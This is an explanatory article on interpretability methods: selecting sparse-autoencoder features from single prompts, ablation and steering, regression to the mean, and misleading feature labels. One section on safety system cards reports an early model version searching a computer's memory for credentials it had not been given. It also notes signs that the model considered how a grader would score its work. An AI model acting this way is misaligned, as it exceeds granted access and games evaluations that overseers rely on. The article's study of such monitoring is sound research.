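# Choosing interpretability features from a single example, and testing whether they generalise

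## What does it mean to choose a feature from one example?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal activity as well as its answers. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work consists of finding features, which are patterns of activity that researchers treat as standing for a concept, such as a bridge, sadness or a bug in a computer program. A large model has millions of candidate features, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers usually find a feature through an example. They give the model a prompt, look at which features become active, notice one that fits the answer strikingly well, and describe it. The description tends to be general ("this feature makes the model name eye doctors") even though the evidence is a single prompt.

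The general description is sometimes true. To find out whether it is, we need to state clearly what it claims, then test it with further prompts and some experiments.

### From a prompt to a score for each next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

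After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The model converts logits $z$ into probabilities with the formula $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is $d$ higher than another's, that token is $e^d$ times as probable. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A long word such as "ophthalmologist" usually comes out in several pieces, and its "score" is the score of the first piece.

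### Features and dictionaries

Partway through the layers, the activations at one position form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. The second is that a network fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, the concepts are present in the activations, but someone has to find their directions.

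A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It rewrites the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

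$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The word "feature" refers both to a direction in the model's activations and to a unit of a dictionary like this one.

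Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The training uses no labels for concepts such as bridges or doctors. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a phrase that seems to fit them.

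### Ablation, steering and the logit difference

In a constructed example, a model completes the prompt "The doctor who examines eyes and operates on cataracts is called an" with "ophthalmologist". Among the active features, a researcher finds one with a label about eyes and another with a label about physicians. Together they seem to explain the answer, because an ophthalmologist is an eye doctor. The prompt on which the researcher noticed the features is called the showcase prompt, and two features that are said to produce one effect together are called a feature pair.

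Two interventions can test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour. Ablation removes the feature's contribution while the model runs, replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Some researchers set the feature to its average instead of to zero. Steering fixes the feature at a chosen strength $c$, replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$, or adds a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{x}$. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

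Researchers measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the score of one possible next token minus the score of another. The choice of the second token determines which feature the difference should respond to. The score of "ophthalmologist" minus the score of "oncologist" should respond to the eye feature, because both are physicians but only the ophthalmologist works with eyes. The score of "ophthalmologist" minus the score of "optician" should respond to the physician feature, because an optician also works with eyes but isn't a physician.

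| Invented scores | ophthalmologist | oncologist | optician | ophthalmologist − oncologist | ophthalmologist − optician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Eye feature ablated | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Physician feature ablated | 15.8 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Ablating the eye feature reduces the logit difference between "ophthalmologist" and "oncologist" by 2.5, which lowers the odds from about 55 to 1 ($e^{4.0}$) to about 4.5 to 1 ($e^{1.5}$). The same ablation reduces the difference between "ophthalmologist" and "optician" by only 0.3, because it lowers the logits of both words by nearly the same amount. A researcher who had compared "ophthalmologist" only with "optician" would have concluded that the eye feature hardly matters. "Ophthalmologist" also stays ahead of the other two words in every row, so someone who read only the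 model's answer would have seen no effect.

### How researchers arrive at a feature

The simplest way to choose a feature is to search the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dictionaries of features for many openly available models, and searching it for "eye" or "physician" returns features with matching labels. This is quick, but a mistake in a label can lead to choosing the wrong feature.

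Another method is to start from a prompt and rank the features by how active they are. Templeton and colleagues describe targeted prompts as their main strategy, and in some cases they used only one. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five are reasonable matches, but someone searching for the Golden Gate Bridge wants only the first, and the five are hard to tell apart using that prompt alone.

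Contrasting prompts helps with this. The researcher keeps the features active on every prompt containing the concept and discards those also active on prompts without it. Templeton and colleagues found the method very useful, particularly for images, where some features were strongly active on almost any picture. When they took the features active on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded those also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, they were left with features for the bridge, San Francisco and landmarks.

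All these methods look at activity. Attribution looks at estimated effect instead. It multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of the logit difference along that feature's direction:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(z_A - z_B)$$

This approximates how ablating the feature would change the score of token $A$ relative to token $B$. It takes much less compute than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for each feature. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the two measures in their case studies.

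A feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. One of those case studies used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and measured the score of "Sacramento" against that of "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, while eight of the ten with the highest attribution were. A California feature had one of the five largest ablation effects but ranked 97th by activity. The paper calls this a "somewhat cherry-picked example", and adds that other comparison tokens brought up features related to trivia questions or places in general.

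An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and also how those features affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a substitute model in which sparse features replace the MLPs. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs and the errors left over by the substitution. The weight of an edge between two features is the activation of the first multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. The full graph is unreadable, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from each of the last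 three words of the name, through features that promote its first letter, to a feature that promotes "DAG". The researchers then perturb features in the original model to test whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the method for making these graphs for open models, noting that they reveal a model's steps only partially. Anyone can now enter a prompt on Neuronpedia and get a graph with labelled features. Each graph still describes only one prompt, a limitation discussed later. All of these ways of choosing a feature also select the top candidate from a very large number, so the chosen feature tends to look better than it is.

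### The trouble with "an"

The showcase prompt ends in "an", which English uses only before a vowel sound. The last token alone therefore favours "ophthalmologist" over "surgeon" and "cardiologist", even without any feature for eyes or physicians. Suppose the dictionary contains a feature that is active on "an" and raises the score of every word that begins with a vowel. If the comparison word is "surgeon", that feature gets a high attribution, and ablating it lowers the score of "ophthalmologist" relative to "surgeon". It therefore looks just as responsible for the answer as the eye feature. Comparing with "oncologist" instead cancels the feature's effect, as long as it raises both words' scores equally. But that comparison would not cancel the effect of a feature that promotes the letters "oph".

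Language models link articles to the words that follow them. The published experiment closest to the ophthalmologist prompt is in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether each model continued with "a" or "an". To get "an" right, the model must have "accountant" ready before it writes the article. They found features for the planned word and tested them in bulk. They counted a feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten most strongly activating texts. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less probable, and raising them to five times their usual activation helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Multiplying randomly selected active features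 did not help.

Both effects appeared mainly on sentences that needed "an" and were close to zero on sentences that needed "a", the more common article. A reader who saw only the accountant sentence would reasonably have concluded that the mechanism covered both articles.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) adds that the choice between "a" and "an" depends causally on a direction that encodes the sound of the coming word. In both studies, the coming word influences the article. The ophthalmologist prompt already contains the article, so there the article would have to influence the prediction of the word. This is an inference, but a modest one, because any competent predictor of English text will use the article as a cue.

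### What real labels are like

Some real features have labels like those in the constructed example. For GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied open model, Neuronpedia lists a feature with two different labels, each generated by a different model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label covers words related to medical conditions, especially in ophthalmology and vision, while GPT-4o mini's covers only ophthalmology terms. A glaucoma leaflet fits both labels, but a page about kidney stones fits only the first, and loosely.

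There is reason to doubt both. The tokens the feature promotes most are "oph", "ophile", "ophy" and "ophone", which appear in words like "bibliophile", "philosophy" and "saxophone" as well as in words about eyes. The SAE also reads the model's activations before the first layer. At that point the vector encodes only the token and its position, because attention has not yet added any context. If the tokenizer produces the same piece "oph" in a medical word and in a surname, the feature's activation can hardly differ between them. Neuronpedia shows a GPT-2 small feature that behaves this way. It activates at about 33 to 37 on "oph" in "Topham", "paedophilia" and "Bopha", and about half as strongly on "roph" in "macrophages" and "dystrophin".

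The same confusion occurs deeper in the network. Neuronpedia labels a feature from layer 8 of GPT-2 small as being about medical conditions of the eye, with the cornea and scleral lenses as examples. The feature's most promoted tokens include "ruption", "porate", "relation", "ridor" and "nea". With "cor" in front, these become corruption, corporate, correlation, corridor and cornea. Most likely, the feature helps to finish words beginning with "cor", and the labelling model happened to be given examples about corneas.

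In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the feature that Neuronpedia labels as eye examinations and procedures is active on 3.772% of tokens, or about one in 27. Eye examinations come up far less often than that in ordinary text.

Physician features on Neuronpedia look somewhat better. One in GPT-2 small promotes "physician", "practitioner" and "doctor", as its label suggests. Another, in Llama 3.1 8B, is active on only 0.007% of tokens, which suits a narrow concept, but the tokens it promotes ("/engine", "ettle") have no visible connection with medicine. Its label could still be right, because a feature can act through later layers without directly promoting related words. These features come from three different models, and from different layers within GPT-2 small, so no two of them form the pair in the constructed example.

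### Three claims in one demonstration

A researcher who shows the ophthalmologist prompt with its two features is usually claiming that the eye feature detects eyes, that it causes the answer, and that one or both of these claims hold on other prompts.

How well a feature detects a concept depends on its specificity and its sensitivity. Specificity is the degree to which the feature stays inactive on prompts without the concept, and sensitivity is the share of prompts with the concept on which it activates. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a language model rate how well the activating passages matched the label. They found sensitivity harder to measure, in part because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. A single prompt about eyes cannot establish either, because it shows only one occasion on which the concept and the activation occurred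 together.

Showing that a feature causes a model's behaviour requires an intervention. The same paper describes a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typing errors in English prose. The paper notes that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs, and then reports the effect of steering it. Setting the feature to a high value on correct code led the model to invent an error message.

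The third claim is about the range over which the other two hold. A claimed effect is incomplete without that range, which could have any of three widths in the ophthalmologist example.

| Range of the claim | A prompt it covers | What it predicts there |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt | "The doctor who examines eyes and operates on cataracts is called an" | Ablating either feature lowers the score of "ophthalmologist" relative to a suitable comparison word |
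| Any wording of the eye question | "My lens has gone cloudy and I need surgery, so my GP is sending me to an" | The same two features are active, and ablating them has the same effect |
| Any medical specialty with its own organ feature | "The doctor who treats diseases of the skin is called a" | A skin feature replaces the eye feature, the physician feature does the same work, and the answer is "dermatologist" |

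Ablation on the showcase prompt can establish the narrowest claim. It gives some support to the middle one and very little to the widest, which is about a general scheme (organ plus physician gives specialist) with the eye feature as one instance. The widest claim is also hard to refute, because a dictionary can lack features for things the model knows. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list all of them. If the scheme fails for kidneys, its defender can say that this dictionary has no kidney feature. Also, many names of specialists take "a", and the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen studied had almost no effect with that article.

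Changing the prompt slightly can show which features relate to the subject and which to the question. When Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team instead of the capital of his state, the features for Bryant and for the Los Angeles Lakers kept their large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not. This is what should happen if the features' labels are right, and the original prompt alone could not have shown this difference.

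### A safety assessment built on selected features

Developers now use selected features to evaluate their own models. Anthropic did this in its April 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. The team listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and found SAE features for them by contrasting pairs of prompts. They also added features that had caught their attention in individual transcripts. When a feature's peak activation on a training transcript reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, the system flagged the transcript for further sorting. Some flagged groups were discarded because the model had only been reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

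Anthropic concludes in the card that when the model broke rules, features indicating some awareness of this were often active. The evidence also includes descriptions of activations from a model trained to put them into words. The company's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes a similar claim, and its summary cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive.

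The steering experiments in the April card show that a feature's label can be misleading about what the feature causes. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying this feature strongly suppressed the search, the opposite of what the label suggests, often because the model stopped and declined to go on. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more frequent and stronger steering made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the act and a sense that it is wrong. This fits the results, but it could not have been guessed from the label. In two other episodes, internal readings suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work, but the card states that nobody tested whether those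 thoughts affected what the model wrote.

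## Why does the best feature on one prompt often do less on the next?

The feature with the largest effect on one prompt will usually have a smaller effect on the next, even if everything was measured correctly. A feature can rank first because it matters in general or because something about that prompt happened to increase its effect. When there are many candidates, both are usually true of the top feature, and only the general part of its effect carries over to a new prompt. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a short calculation shows how large the drop can be.

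### Average effects and prompt-specific effects

Suppose the researcher in the ophthalmologist example ignores the labels. They ablate every pair of active features on the showcase prompt and keep the pair that most lowers the score of "ophthalmologist" relative to a fixed comparison word. Call that drop, in logits, the pair's effect. The effect of pair $j$ on prompt $p$ has two parts:

$$y_{jp} = \mu_j + e_{jp}$$

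Here $\mu_j$ is the pair's average effect over all the prompts the claim covers, and $e_{jp}$ is whatever this particular prompt adds or takes away. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the average effects across pairs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the prompt-specific parts. If the researcher averages each pair's effect over $n$ selection prompts, the prompt-specific parts partly cancel and their variance falls to $\sigma^2/n$. The observed average $\bar{y}_j$ then has variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, and its covariance with $\mu_j$ is $\tau^2$. When both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, the best prediction of $\mu_j$ is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

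$$E[\mu_j \mid \bar{y}_j] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\;\bar{y}_j$$

The fraction is the share of variation in observed effects that comes from lasting differences between pairs. If changing the prompt hardly changes the effects, the fraction is close to 1 and the researcher can expect about the same effect on the next prompt.

### The best of 1,770 pairs

Sixty active features form $60 \times 59/2 = 1{,}770$ pairs. If $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.6$ logits (invented numbers, like the earlier ones), the observed effects on a single prompt have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04+0.36} \approx 0.63$. The largest of 1,770 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best pair should show an effect of about 2.15 logits, which multiplies the odds of "ophthalmologist" over the comparison word by more than eight. But the pair's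 expected average effect is only $0.04/0.40 = 0.10$ of the observed effect, or about 0.2 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

The effect will vary widely around 0.2 from one new prompt to the next. Under these assumptions, it has the opposite sign on more than a third of new prompts and reaches 2.15 again on about one in a thousand.

| Selection prompts | Fraction that carries over | Effect the best pair shows | Its expected average effect |
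|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Selecting on more prompts finds a better pair, even though its measured effect is smaller. A pair chosen on 40 prompts with a measured effect of 0.75 logits probably has nearly three times the average effect of one chosen on a single prompt with a measured effect of 2.15 logits.

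The fraction doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With 60 candidates instead of 1,770, the best would show an effect of about 1.5 logits on one prompt and have an expected average effect of 0.15. A wider search therefore finds slightly better pairs, but the observed effect grows ten times as fast as the real one. This does no harm if the researcher then shrinks the observed effect. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes the expected value given the observation as "immune to selection bias", because it already accounts for the luck that helped the winner rank first.

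The researcher can't work out the fraction from one prompt, because the effects have a standard deviation of 0.63 but there is no way to tell how much of that comes from $\tau$ and how much from $\sigma$. If the researcher repeats all 1,770 ablations on another prompt within the range of the claim, the correlation between the two lists of effects estimates $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is the fraction for $n=1$. A correlation near 0.1 would mean that the ranking on the showcase prompt poorly predicts the ranking on any other prompt.

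### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the effects are normally distributed, centred on zero and independent. All three assumptions are doubtful for features, but some matter more than others.

If the candidates have a positive average effect $m$, the prediction shrinks towards $m$ instead of zero. A positive average is likely when the researcher has already narrowed the list to features that seem relevant. With $m = 0.5$ and the same variances, a feature with an observed effect of 2.15 has a predicted average effect of $0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.65 \approx 0.67$.

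The assumption of normality matters more, because it rules out a dictionary in which nearly all pairs do nothing and a very few do a lot. Someone who believes in the eye-and-physician pair has roughly that kind of dictionary in mind. Suppose one pair has an average effect of 2 logits, the other 1,769 have none, and $\sigma$ is still 0.6. If the top pair shows 2.15 logits on one prompt, it has a little over a one-in-three chance of being the pair with the real effect, so its expected average effect is about 0.7 logits. That is much higher than under the normal model, but the top pair is still more likely to be one with no average effect.

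Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined a correction that drops the assumption of normal average effects. If $s^2$ is the variance of the prompt-specific error and $f(y)$ is the distribution of the observed effects over all candidates, then

$$E[\mu_j \mid y_j] = y_j + s^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y_j)$$

When $f$ is normal with variance $\tau^2+s^2$, the second term equals $-s^2y_j/(\tau^2+s^2)$, and the formula reduces to the one above. Otherwise the researcher estimates $f$ from the histogram of all 1,770 effects, so whoever ran the search has to keep every effect, not just the best feature's.

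Pairs that share a feature are not independent, and each feature belongs to 59 pairs. In the extreme case, a pair's effect is the sum of its two features' effects. Then there are only 60 independent numbers, and the best pair consists of the two best features. If the standard deviation for pairs is still 0.63, the best pair should have an effect of about 1.9 logits instead of 2.15. The fraction stays at 0.10, so the conclusion hardly changes.

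Dependence between prompts is a much bigger problem. The variance falls to $\sigma^2/n$ only if the prompt-specific parts are independent, and ten small rewordings of the cataract question share most of theirs. If those parts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, ten prompts give a fraction of 0.12 instead of 0.53. Neuroscientists call the mistake of counting related observations as if they were independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

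### The winner's curse

Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered three options that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates that have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A larger $\tau$ reduces the disappointment from selected features in the same way.

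Selecting effects that pass a threshold exaggerates them much as picking the maximum does. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that when researchers report only statistically significant results, the relative overestimate grows as statistical power falls. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and one prompt gives very little of it. With $\sigma = 0.6$, an observed effect must exceed about 1.18 logits to pass the usual 5% threshold. A pair with a true average effect of 0.2 passes about 6% of the time, and whenever it passes in the right direction, its observed effect is at least 5.9 times the true one.

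Geneticists often test a million or more genetic variants at once and follow up those with the strongest apparent effects, so they have seen the consequences on a large scale. According to *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, Palmer and Pe'er examined 100 published studies and found the winner's curse to be a key reason results failed to replicate. Correcting for it improved the agreement between original and repeat studies, although it overcorrected, especially in small samples. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* reports that, in simulations with a million variants, a smaller share of the significant effects were badly overestimated as the sample grew from 30,000 people to 300,000.

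### Double dipping

The closest parallel to choosing features comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels and measures a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to a task and then analyse only those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for using the same data for selection and analysis when the selection can influence the result. They found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals.

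One of their demonstrations shows that splitting the data is not enough if the test data has already been used for selection. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs of the scanner and tested it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but it did equally well on random numbers. When the team selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the type of object, which was still significant. A researcher who finds a feature pair using all the available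 prompts and then sets some aside as a test set makes the same mistake.

In another demonstration, they simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B in the same data. A showed a significant advantage in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected by chance, because the selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to raise A. Logit differences can be biased in the same way. If a pair is selected for having the largest effect on "ophthalmologist" minus "oncologist", its effect on "ophthalmologist" minus "optician" is inflated too, because the score of "ophthalmologist" appears in both.

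In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues estimated that even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74, because brain scans and personality questionnaires are unreliable. Many papers reported higher correlations, so they asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated theirs. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show that this method can produce strong correlations by chance, Vul and his co-authors compared temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. They averaged only the strongest matches and obtained a correlation of −0.87.

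Their critics mostly disputed the cause and severity of the inflation. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. Choosing features from a single prompt with a strict threshold has the same problem. The features that pass will mostly have exaggerated measured effects, even though the threshold seems cautious.

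Five participants from different sides of the dispute later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. None disputed that circular estimates tend to be too large. Nichols thought that circular analyses produced few false discoveries, and that the bias vanished as the true effect grew. Vul called the estimates meaningless for inference because nobody can tell how inflated they are. Lindquist saw no inherent problem in reporting them beside a valid test of whether the effect exists, as long as readers know what they are. A researcher showing one prompt could follow Lindquist and report the 2.15 logits as the effect on the prompt that selected the pair. The figure is misleading only as an estimate for other prompts.

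### What the statisticians recommend

The simplest remedy is to choose the pair on one set of data and measure its effect on a held-out set. When data are scarce, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The researcher must repeat the selection from scratch in every round. If the selected pair changes between rounds, that suggests the original winner was lucky.

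Another remedy is to select by a criterion that cannot influence the result. A neuroscientist can define a region by anatomy alone, and an interpretability researcher can choose an eye feature by its label before looking at any effect. Choosing a feature by its activity on the showcase prompt doesn't qualify, because if the feature happens to be unusually active there, ablating it removes an unusually large contribution.

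A researcher can also avoid selection by reporting all the candidates and correcting for their number. Bennett, Miller and Wolford argued for such corrections in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon, whose brain appeared active when they left the correction out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study. In *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), statisticians call for methods of this kind for researchers who screen thousands of neurons, and note that interpretability research has no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation generalises.

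*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one such method to SAE features. It uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the task. An original feature counts as a discovery only if it beats its copy by a wide enough margin. The paper guarantees that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false, but methods that control the false discovery rate limit the average share over many repetitions, so the share in any one list can be higher. The method tests whether a feature carries information about the task, but does not measure how much the model's answer would change if the feature were removed.

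Finally, a researcher can correct the estimate, with the shrinkage formula or by simulation. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) proposes generating artificial data sets from the estimated effects, selecting the winner in each, and measuring how far its simulated estimate exceeds the effect used to generate it. This works in many cases where Efron's approach is intractable, though Efron's does slightly better where both apply. Neither method can replace testing on new prompts here, because a single prompt gives no estimate of $\sigma$.

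### A small average effect or a large conditional one?

The analogy with brain imaging does not extend to measurement noise. Such noise makes up much of the variation in a brain scan, so scanning the same person again gives a different result. A language model, however, gives practically the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt. The 2.15 logits are therefore a real effect on the showcase prompt, and repeating the measurement will confirm it. The "noise" in the calculation is the variation from prompt to prompt, some of which may be systematic.

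A pair might have an effect of 2 logits on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest. Its average effect would be 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts. A pair whose effects vary randomly around 0.2 can have the same average and standard deviation, but the two should be described differently. If the large effects occur whenever the prompt mentions surgery, the researcher has found a pair that matters in questions about eye surgery, which is a real discovery but narrower than the original claim.

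To find out, the researcher needs to state the condition and then write new prompts that are similar except that only some mention surgery. If the condition is real, the effect should be near 2 logits on nearly all the surgery prompts and near zero on the others. If the showcase result was a fluke, the effects in both groups should scatter around 0.2. In this example, even five prompts per group would usually be enough to tell which is true.

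Researchers can't confirm the condition on the same prompts that suggested it, because among twenty prompts with scattered effects they can nearly always find a property shared by the few with the highest effects. Sorting prompts by their results can mislead in a related way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience, in which researchers see no overall change in a group of neurons and so divide them by initial activity. The quiet neurons then appear to become more active and the busy ones less active, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern without any real change. Similarly, if a researcher sorts prompts by a pair's effect on one wording and then tries another wording, the strongest effects will tend to fall and the weakest to rise.

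### Choices that enlarge the search

The figure of 1,770 pairs leaves out the researcher's other choices, which are the layer, the token position, the steering strength and the output to show. Ten layers, five positions, four strengths and three comparison words give 600 versions of the experiment, or over a million combinations when multiplied by the number of pairs. If the effects of all these combinations were independent and had the same spread as before, the largest would be about 3.1 logits on one prompt. Neighbouring layers and similar strengths give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than the number of pairs alone suggests.

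Researchers can make these choices without noticing that they are searching. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study in which the researchers openly chose their time windows after inspecting the recordings. It adds that researchers more often go back and forth between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Moving to a different layer because the graph looks clearer there is the same kind of choice. The choice of steering strength is especially suspect, because in Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview the direction of the effect sometimes depended on it.

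The choice of output matters too, since chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. If a steered model mentions eye doctors in 10% of its replies, a researcher who generates ten replies has about a 65% chance of getting at least one such reply to show.

A fair comparison runs the same search on random features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether editing selected features can change the verb a model chooses, and uses separate sentence templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and confirmation. At each step of the selection, it adds the feature that most increases the new verb's score relative to the original verb's. It also runs this search on three random sets of active features and averages the results. In the ophthalmologist example, the equivalent would be to compare the winning pair with the best pair from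 an equally thorough search among random features. Comparing it with a single random pair would be unfair, because the winning pair was chosen from many and may have scored highest partly by chance.

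## Do features mean what their most striking examples suggest?

A feature's label can be as misleading as its measured effect, for much the same reason. The label is based on the few passages the feature responds to most strongly, so it can overstate both the feature's sensitivity and its specificity. Since 2021, several groups have tested labels on wider sets of text and found that many fit the feature's responses poorly.

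### One neuron, three meanings

An early warning came from a study of BERT, a Google model that turns sentences into vectors instead of continuing them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the model 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at a marker that BERT places at the start, and treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron. They then looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each collection.

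In the Quora collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have given the neuron a confident label.

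To see how common this was, two annotators read each of a series of ten-sentence sets. A set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons and 82% of the 33 random directions, but in only 14% of the 29 random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

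The most damaging result is that the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for neurons, even though training gave those directions no particular role. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a particular role in the model. Bolukbasi and his co-authors explain this mostly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the same direction has a different group of similar sentences at its far end in each collection. The annotators contributed too, as some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

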